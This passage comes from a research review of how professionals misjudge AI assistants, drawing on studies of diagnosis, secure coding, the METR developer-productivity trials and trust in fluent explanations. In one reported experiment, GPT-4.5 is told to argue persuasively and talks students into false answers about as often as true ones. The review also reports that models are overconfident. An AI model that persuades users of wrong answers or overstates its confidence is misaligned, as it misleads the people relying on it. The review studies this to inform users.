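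Doctors may notice that advice is poor without being able to improve on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw a chat model's answer and then tried again. When that answer was biased, their second diagnosis was usually no better than their first, and sometimes worse. They were also much more likely to rate biased answers as neutral or bad. The estimates are too imprecise to show the size of either effect, but the ratings suggest that many of the doctors were not simply fooled. Because the diseases were rare, doctors who distrusted the model's answer may not have known the right one.

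The order in which doctors see the advice also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians resisted wrong advice from chat models fairly well, but deferred to it more when they saw it before forming their own view. The radiologists in the aneurysm study were told to look at the AI's marks first, which may have increased its influence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite order. Ten trainee radiologists had their own earlier ratings in front of them when they saw the AI's output, and changed only 9.7% of those ratings. That figure doesn't measure how well they resisted wrong advice, because in many cases the AI may have given them no reason to change their rating.

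### How doctors can ignore good advice and follow bad advice

Doctors seem to have trusted GPT-4 too little in the trial by Goh and colleagues, and ChatGPT too much in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues. The same habit could explain both, because the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists can lead one person to trust AI too little in some cases and too much in others.

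Suppose an AI flags a condition on two X-rays, each time with evidence of strength 20. The radiologist recommends follow-up if the chance of disease seems higher than one in three, roughly the threshold implied by the choices in the Stanford experiment. The radiologist thinks the first patient has a 20% chance of the condition and the second a 5% chance.

| | Radiologist's own estimate | Estimate after seeing the AI (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) | Estimate with correct weights | Radiologist's decision |
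|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 20% | 39% | 83% | Changes to follow-up |
| Second patient | 5% | 14% | 51% | Still no follow-up |

If the first patient turns out to be healthy, the AI has led the radiologist to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. If the second turns out to be ill, the radiologist has ignored a correct warning. The same radiologist makes both errors while giving the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserves. Giving it even less weight would have prevented the first error, and giving it more would have prevented the second.

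Researchers usually detect underuse by comparing people who have an AI with the AI alone, over a set of cases on which the AI does well, but they detect harm by looking at the cases it gets wrong. Almost anyone who gives an AI some weight, but not complete trust, will therefore look too sceptical on the first measure and too trusting on the second, as BCG's consultants may have done.

The amount of trust is only part of the problem. Some radiologists misunderstood what the AI's middling estimates meant, and no single level of trust would have corrected that. They needed to respond differently to different outputs. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own accuracy gained more from AI. This makes sense, because the right response to an AI's estimate depends partly on how reliable the radiologist's own judgment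 is.

### Results from real clinics

In reading experiments, no patient depends on the answer, and researchers often include many more errors than an AI would normally make. Trials in clinics avoid both problems, but they seldom show how doctors respond to an individual error, because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong.

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. AI support raised the number of cancers found. If radiologists had stopped looking carefully when the AI flagged nothing, more cancers should have surfaced between screenings. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI and 1.76 in the group without, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

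Any harm from misplaced reliance was therefore too small to cancel the benefits. MASAI does not show how radiologists did on the cancers that the AI missed, where readers of older mammograms had lost the most. Besides advising radiologists, the AI sorted the mammograms so that most had one human reader instead of two, which cut the reading workload by 44%. In that respect, the trial tested a division of labour like the one Agarwal and colleagues recommend, as well as assistance.

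AI help has worked in colonoscopy too. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors whose software highlighted possible growths in real time found precancerous ones in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. But in a separate study, after doctors had used such software routinely, the share of patients in whom they found these growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. If the decline is real, doctors would be less likely to catch growths the software missed, and an experiment that measured their unaided skill only after the decline would underestimate the harm.

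Hospitals can also use a weak system without noticing. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given a patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use had not revealed the problem, and a doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of working out such a figure.

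*Black Box Warning* cites a rare study of how doctors respond to particular software errors in practice. The software had wrongly labelled electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent blood clots.

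## Software developers' misjudgement of AI help, 2022 to 2026

Software developers can run an assistant's code to see whether it works, a check that doctors often lack. But this reveals only the faults they think to test for. A program can do its job and still let an attacker read its users' data, so security tasks are a good test of whether people catch an assistant's less obvious mistakes.

### Working code with security flaws

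Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people short programming tasks with security pitfalls. Of the 47 participants in the final analysis, 33 had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 worked without AI. Both groups could search the web. Only 15% were professionals, and most of the others were undergraduates.

People with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks that the researchers analysed.

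| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Limiting access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

On the fifth task, written in the language C, the results were mixed.

The size of the harm is very uncertain, because each person in the unaided group accounts for seven percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for people's experience and corrected for testing several tasks, no single task showed a significant difference, and the combined effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Perry and colleagues also write that 7% of the unaided group left their database code open to a common attack, but their own breakdown of the answers adds up to 21%.

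On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. On the folder task, assistant users who wrote insecure code rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code. People who know about security may both distrust the assistant and fix its code, so this difference does not prove that trust caused the flaws.

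One participant's work on the signing task shows how insecure code could pass a developer's tests. The assistant's code failed to run because a line was missing. The participant worked out the problem from the error messages, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it once it passed. The code was insecure, but the tests did not cover security. On the folder task, some people who wrote secure code had found the necessary precaution by searching the web. Perry and colleagues think people with the assistant may have searched less. If so, the assistant replaced a source of information instead of adding to it, which is one way Good's guarantee can fail.

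For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues hired 44 freelance developers to do two Java tasks involving security APIs, ready-made functions for jobs such as setting up an encrypted connection. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers told them that security would count.

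Copilot helped the developers write working code but did not make that code significantly more secure. Only two people mentioned security in their prompts, and many did not recognise that their finished code was insecure. When the researchers later explicitly asked for security in their prompts, Copilot avoided some of the mistakes but not all.

The loss of security that Perry and colleagues found therefore did not reappear, but developers again failed to notice flaws. One possible reason is that developers often misuse these functions without AI, so few of their answers would have been secure anyway. That also means Copilot may not have caused their misplaced confidence. The other user experiments that Mousavi and colleagues review are no more alarming. In a study of 58 students, those with Codex produced at most 10% more critical security bugs than those without. In another, Copilot made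 code more secure only on the harder problems.

### Reviewing code that AI has written

By 2026, coding agents could change a project's files and submit the changes as a pull request, which someone reviews before adding them to the project. Many developers were therefore judging finished code they had not written.

Developers report being careful with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked them the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% initially trusted the AI pull requests less, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts, 44% would block a change written by AI, compared with 19% for one written by a person.

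*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) casts doubt on whether this caution affects decisions. In its experiment, 385 participants reviewed code and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers labelled some revisions as human work and others as AI work, but the label had no statistically supported effect. Participants did accept more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

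Evidence on the effect of labelling code as AI-generated is mixed. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 28 students in which those told that code came from a language model put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. They also cite studies of real projects in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review. Developers may skip review partly because checking takes effort. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that developers tend to avoid working out how code functions when their priority is to finish a task.

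### A trial on developers' own projects

The best-known experiment with professional developers measured their speed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran it between February and June 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had worked on them for an average of five years.

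Each developer listed tasks they needed to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided randomly, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

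Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although almost everyone had expected AI to make them faster. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
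| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

At these rates, a job that takes an hour without AI takes about 71 minutes with it, while the developers believed it took 48.

Like the consultants' errors, the slowdown is puzzling because the developers were free to ignore the AI. If they had realised it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, and the slowdown should have been close to zero. Becker and colleagues therefore list overoptimism about AI as one of the likely causes.

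### How catching mistakes can still cost time

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They were also idle slightly more often.

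Unlike people in the experiments who accepted a wrong answer, a developer who never accepts bad code has a harmful switch rate (w) of zero, but still has to spend time reading it. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand. Prompting the assistant and reading its code takes 20 minutes, and tidying good code takes another ten. A successful attempt then takes 30 minutes, while a failed one takes 80 because the developer has to start again by hand. If 30% of attempts succeed, the average is 65 minutes, which is slower than working by hand. At 40% the average is 60 minutes, the same as working by hand, and at 70% it falls to 45.

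One developer in the trial spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code by hand.

The researchers considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' optimism, the AI's low reliability, the size and complexity of the projects, the developers' familiarity with the projects, and their unwritten knowledge, which the AI lacked. One developer gave the example of a line of code that had to stay for compatibility with older data. The AI had not been given that data, so it could not identify the line as necessary.

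Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in, and several found AI most useful on unfamiliar work. One estimated that a task involving a feature they had never used would have taken three more hours without AI. This fits the pattern among consultants and doctors, in which people who do well alone have less to gain. But the researchers warn that the trial was too small to give reliable results for subsets of tasks.

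### Objections to the slowdown

There is some evidence against the most obvious objection, that the developers did not know how to use the tool. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although nearly all had used chat models. But those with Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. This does not rule out gains from much longer practice or better prompting.

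Taking part in a trial may also have changed how people worked. Some said they had used AI more than was productive because they were in an experiment, but the researchers found no clear difference in slowdown between heavy and normal users. Others may have done more work on each task because AI made extra features easy to add. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the time the task was forecast to take, though this could be chance (p = 0.16). However, the slowdown was smaller among those who said their tasks had grown than among those who said they had not, which counts against this explanation.

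A developer might also knowingly accept slower work because it is easier. Some found that AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A preference for easier work would explain why they chose to use AI, but not why they thought they were faster.

One participant's experience suggests how work with AI can feel faster than it is. This developer was the only active maintainer of a project that recreates much of a web browser, and did nine tasks with AI and ten without. The assistant repeatedly failed to follow the conventions of neighbouring files and got stuck on simple formatting errors. Two of the AI tasks, forecast at half an hour and an hour, each took more than four hours. Even so, the developer found that getting the assistant to do everything felt like a game and was more engaging than writing dozens of similar tests by hand. The lost time became obvious when the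 developer looked back through notes made after each task.

The same developer rejected inexperience as the main explanation and cautioned against drawing conclusions from single tasks, because forecasts had been both too high and too low, with and without AI. Sixteen people is a small sample, and the confidence interval comes close to zero, so the slowdown could have been slight.

### What the developers got wrong

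The gap between the developers' estimate and the measured result is much larger than the slowdown. The developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would have been wrong even if AI had not affected their speed.

A 19% slowdown would have been hard for any one developer to detect. Nobody did the same job twice, once with AI and once without, and each person did only about 15 tasks, which varied in length from minutes to hours. Someone who expected to save 24% might reasonably lower their estimate only a little after such weak evidence, as the developers did on average, so their mistake came partly from their initial expectations.

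The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell which tasks were long, but on average they were wrong about whether AI would shorten them.

The trial is weaker evidence about tasks outside an assistant's competence, because it measured time and the researchers did not choose tasks that the AI would get wrong. Many tasks were partly within the AI's competence. In early tests on several of the same projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution, but it tended to leave out required documentation and tests. The projects' reviewers held work done with and without AI to high standards, and the researchers saw no obvious difference in quality. The trial does not show that developers produced wrong code, or that AI slows down people who are new to a project.

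### A second trial spoiled by reluctance to work without AI

METR started another trial in August 2025, as developers were moving to agents that could complete longer jobs by themselves. By February 2026, ten developers from the earlier trial and 47 new ones had worked on more than 800 tasks, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) no longer trusted the trial's design. They explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

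The returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower), and the newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster (interval: 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. The estimate for the returning developers is still very different from the 19% slowdown in the earlier trial, though only ten of the original 16 took part.

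The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another did none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI.

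Suppose that AI cuts the time needed for half of a developer's tasks by 40% and saves no time on the other half, and that all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The true average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds from the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, such tasks make up only a third of those that remain, and the trial will measure a saving of about 13%.

Other problems made the figures even less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR (2026) considers it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this on conversations with participants and describes its data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

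### Whether developers can predict where AI will help

METR's argument that the estimates are too low assumes that developers can predict to some extent which tasks AI will speed up, and that they hold those tasks back. If the developer in the example had no idea which tasks these were, the held-back tasks would be a random mix, and the trial would still measure a saving of 20%. The earlier trial had shown, however, that developers' predictions of where AI helps were wrong on average.

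A reanalysis of the data that METR released offers a rough test of whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. Before a coin toss decided whether they could use AI on a task, developers forecast how long the task would take with and without it, so the forecasts could not reflect how the work went. AI reduced the time by about 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

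This is the closest any of these trials comes to testing whether professionals know where an assistant's competence ends. The result suggests that developers could identify the more suitable tasks to some extent. But a 12% saving comes to an hour only on a task that would otherwise take more than eight hours. Unless most of these tasks were that long, developers greatly overestimated the time they would save.

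The modest difference between 12% and 5% may not be real. The reanalysis gives no margin of error, and its author chose the one-hour cutoff after trying alternatives, partly because it made the difference larger. The cutoff also separates long tasks from short ones, since nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute job. If AI helps more with long tasks, developers could appear to predict its usefulness just by knowing which tasks are long, which the earlier trial showed they could do. A better test would compare tasks of similar length and use the percentage of time developers expected to save.

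Another difficulty is that developers held back from the study some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and those tasks would best show whether such expectations are right.

### Later evidence from METR

Developers' estimates of their own gains have grown since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much it raised the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. For March 2025, when the first trial was under way, the median estimate was 1.3 times. The respondents were different people from the trial's participants and did different work, so the trial does not prove them wrong.

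METR found some signs of exaggeration. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the earlier overestimates and adjusted their answers, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that suited AI less well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the results may not be typical of technical workers.

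By November 2026, METR was trying a design in which developers could not hold back tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with the older Opus 4.6. Because both groups had AI, the experiment shows how much a better assistant can speed up work on one task, but not how either group would have done without AI.

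## Why skilled people misjudge where an assistant fails

The developers who mistakenly thought AI had saved them time had been using it for weeks, and the consultants who overrated ChatGPT after BCG's data science trial had just spent up to three hours with it. Research since 2024 suggests several reasons why experience with an assistant doesn't prevent such mistakes. People may judge an assistant as they would a colleague, mistake fluent writing for accuracy, stop checking after a run of good answers, or let the assistant do work that would have led them to their own answer. Most of the experiments behind these explanations used online volunteers or students, so it is uncertain how well the explanations apply to professionals.

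### Judging an assistant like a colleague

An assistant with a jagged frontier can do something difficult and still fail at easy work. This happens less often with colleagues, because people who can solve hard equations can usually do simple sums, so it makes sense to trust them with easy work after seeing them do something difficult. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a study of how people generalise from an AI's answers. The researchers asked online volunteers how likely a language model was to get a question right, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

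For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did change their estimate, they could be badly wrong. For example, people who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2, which answered the economics question correctly, got the arithmetic wrong.

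Vafa and colleagues used these judgements to estimate what people would expect of eight real models after seeing one answer from each. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when trusting a wrong answer was no worse than rejecting a right one, but least well when it was 99 times worse. A likely reason is that a strong model gives many right answers, which raise people's expectations even for questions it will get wrong. However, GPT-4 was barely worse than the others in the high-stakes case, where all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. Professionals have also usually seen far more than one answer from the assistant they use.

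Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI, which they call human projection. They gave 414 school maths problems to people and to an early version of ChatGPT, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. But volunteers expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on problems that people find easy and underestimated it on those that people find hard.

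The volunteers also updated their expectations as if ChatGPT were a human student. A success raised their expectations more when the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more when the problem was easy. However, the experiment measured these changes only on other hard problems, so it does not show whether success on hard work makes people trust an AI with easy work.

A later experiment comes closer to testing that by having 117 volunteers decide whether to give maths problems to a person or an AI. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. The volunteers practised on 60 problems, saw the result each time, and then chose who would do ten problems of each kind.

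People chose differently depending on how the researchers presented the AI. When it was called Morgan and given a human-like logo, 34% of volunteers handed it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when it was described as a "black box". Handing over everything would produce 13.2 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy, so this common mistake would lower the average score only slightly. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description also made people less likely to hand over everything, but it did not lead more of them to choose the best policy.

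Projection can also make people reject a useful assistant. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a parenting chatbot that gave mostly very useful answers, but they showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its failures. These answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were much stranger. Of the parents who saw the more human mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

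A more recent paper, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of projection in an experiment with 577 American adults. Each participant saw ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Those who had seen more failures bid less, but it made little difference whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

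One reason may be that the pattern was easy to see, because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and participants saw a summary of the results before bidding. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an AI whose failures are unlike a human's if they can tell where those failures will occur. Professionals seldom get such a clear demonstration. Even that may not be enough, since *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

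### Why a good average says little about the next task

Gans's economic model shows how a user who avoids projection and makes no errors of reasoning can still misjudge an assistant.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The assistant has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its expected error on a task depends on the distances to the nearest known point on each side:

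error = (distance to the left × distance to the right) / (length of the gap)

The assistant's error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two of them. Users know how good the assistant is on average, but not where the known points are. They gain 1 − error/q from relying on it, where q is the error above which they would do better without it. Tasks where mistakes do serious harm have a low q.

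Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, as in Gans's bridge example, and q is 1.5.

| Where the task falls | Assistant's error | Gain from relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a short gap | 0.5 | +0.67 |
| 1 metre into a long gap | 0.875 | +0.42 |
| 2 metres into a long gap | 1.5 | 0 |
| Middle of a long gap | 2.0 | −0.33 |

The average gain across all tasks is 0.24, so a user who must either always or never use the assistant should always use it. But 40% of the tasks lie in the middle four metres of the long gaps, and on those the user would do better alone. If users could recognise these tasks and do them alone, the average gain would rise to 0.33.

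Testing the assistant on a similar task may not reveal the problem. A user who tries it one metre into a long gap between known points will find it useful, but its error is more than twice as large three metres further on. The user can't tell how far a good result extends without knowing where the next known point is. Gans shows that users can learn this from experience, but only slowly when tasks vary in many ways or reliability changes abruptly from one task to the next.

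A better model helps, but users may respond by giving it riskier work. Doubling the number of known points, so that the gaps are 1 and 4 metres, would halve every error. If q stayed at 1.5, relying on the assistant would then be worthwhile for every task. But if users began to hand over work where mistakes do twice as much harm, q would fall to 0.75, and they would again be worse off on 40% of tasks.

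The model is not based on data from real users, and tasks at work do not lie along a line. It also assumes that users know the assistant's average error. Even so, the Kleding case may have resembled the middle of a long gap for consultants who knew GPT-4 mainly from work it did well.

### Mistaking fluent writing for accuracy

Users might avoid this problem if they could tell from an answer itself whether it was likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 people online and showed each person 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. After reading the model's explanation, people estimated the chance that its answer was right.

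With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer as more likely to be correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities the models calculated for their own answers would favor the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

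In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. People were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

A weakness of this research is that the participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. They had to rely on the wording because they could not judge the content. A doctor reading an explanation of a diagnosis can draw on medical knowledge, so the results probably exaggerate how badly professionals would do in their own field.

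*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a similar test with DeepSeek R1, a newer model that works through a problem at length before answering. The participants, 25 in each of five groups, were high-school graduates who judged answers to difficult science and maths problems. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted it 57% of the time, compared with 66% for people who also saw an argument in its favour.

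The researchers conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures are less clear. The argument raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers from roughly 53% to 58%. Because acceptance of right answers rose more, the argument may also have helped people distinguish them from wrong ones. Each group was small, so both estimates are imprecise.

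*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that wrong answers can be as convincing as right ones. In the first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer. On the final question, where GPT-4.5 always disagreed with the student, it persuaded them 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% of the time when it was true. The difference could be due to chance, but the true answers clearly had no large advantage. These rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary use, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the students were unsure and had told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible.

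GPT-4 also defended its answers at length when consultants challenged it, although nobody had told it to persuade them. Wording that reflected a model's confidence would only partly help, because that confidence is unreliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88% but their accuracy was 79%, and that the gap grew on harder questions. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 percentage points when judging whether text contained invented claims.

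Even if a model's average confidence matches its accuracy, its confidence in each answer may not show which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model withholds its least certain answers. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### When checking seems unnecessary

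If the wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right, people have to check it some other way. Suppose an assistant is right 98% of the time and each check takes ten minutes. A professional who checks everything will spend an average of more than eight hours to find one error. After 20 checks, there is a 67% chance that they have found none. Unless an undetected error would do more harm than losing a day's work, they have good reason to stop checking.

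This explanation fits the recruiters who spent less time on each application when they had a more accurate AI. It also fits a survey of 319 knowledge workers, described by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. In that survey, workers with more confidence in an AI reported putting less critical thought into the tasks they used it for. But these were the workers' own accounts, and they may have trusted the AI more on tasks that needed less thought.

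People who stop checking also lose the chance to find out that the assistant has become unreliable, or that they have moved to a kind of task it does badly. Jones and colleagues show how much this feedback matters by comparing participants who learned the right answer after each conversation with participants who did not.

| | Persuaded by an assistant that was always right | Persuaded by an assistant that was always wrong |
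|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to resist the assistant that was always wrong. Feedback helped a great deal but did not fully protect them. In the first experiment, 61% of students accepted the assistant's answer to a final question they were unsure about, even though they had just seen it give four wrong answers in a row.

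In these results, trust tended to start high and fall only when people learned of errors. People may therefore stop checking an assistant before it has a good record, as long as they don't hear about its mistakes. Professionals often get feedback late or not at all. A consultant may never learn whether another brand would have been a better investment, and a radiologist may not hear what happened to a patient. Even developers, who can run their code, may not learn of a security flaw for years.

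### Having no answer of one's own to compare

People need something to compare an assistant's answer with before they can check it. A consultant who read GPT-4's summary of the interviews instead of the interviews could only judge whether its recommendation sounded right.

Professionals can detect an assistant's mistakes far better by comparing its answers with their own than by judging its wording. Suppose a professional working alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the assistant's. They will disagree with at least 80% of its wrong answers, but only 20% of its right ones. On the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, counting ties as half, disagreement would distinguish right from wrong answers at least 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the people who read explanations.

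The evidence that people go wrong because they lack their own answer is mostly indirect. Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants could not solve, and those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly just 54% of the time. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments persuaded people more than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer. This suggests that a firm view helps people recognize a bad argument, although people can be confident in an answer without having worked it out.

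People can also be more confident in an answer than in the assistant that helped them reach it. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), who made decisions with help from a language model, rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 and in the AI's answers at 3.41. People who are sceptical of AI in general may still not question an answer it shaped if they regard that answer as their own.

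Clinicians deferred more to wrong advice when they saw it before forming their own view, which fits this explanation. But forming a view first does not always protect people. Radiographers who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's answer still gave up some of their correct answers, and so did students in the same experiment. A person whose answer differs from the AI's still has to decide which one to believe.

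Long use of automation may also make it harder to form an independent answer. Margondai and colleagues cite research from aviation in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. They are more doubtful about the study in which doctors who had routinely used AI found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before. That study included only 19 doctors, and the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that could have affected the result.

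### How well the explanations fit professionals

Each explanation fits some of the professionals in earlier experiments, but none fits them all.

| Explanation | Results that fit | Results that fit poorly | Who took part in the most direct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging AI like a colleague | Consultants overrated ChatGPT after using it on data science tasks | Radiologists gave an accurate AI too little weight | Online volunteers and parents |
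| Mistaking fluency for accuracy | Consultants found GPT-4's reasons convincing | Missing marks misled mammogram readers, although there was no text to persuade them | Online volunteers and students |
| Not checking | Recruiters spent less time per application with a better AI | Most developers said they read every line of AI code | Recruiters, online volunteers and students |
| Having no answer of one's own | Clinicians deferred more when they saw the advice first | Radiographers gave up right answers they had already formed | Clinicians, but only through the order in which they saw advice |

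The explanation based on checking has the strongest evidence from professionals, which comes from Dell'Acqua's randomized experiment with recruiters. But the recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, so the fact that they spent less time does not show that they misjudged it. The experiment is better evidence that people save effort than that they fail to see where an assistant is weak.

Human projection has been studied in the most carefully designed experiments, but it has not been tested directly on professionals. It could explain why some consultants trusted GPT-4 on the Kleding case. The case was fairly easy by human standards, since most of their unaided colleagues solved it. The consultants could also see GPT-4 write a polished memo in seconds. If they took the memo as a sign of general ability, they would have expected GPT-4 to choose the right brand too. The experiment did not measure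 what they expected of GPT-4, so this is a guess.

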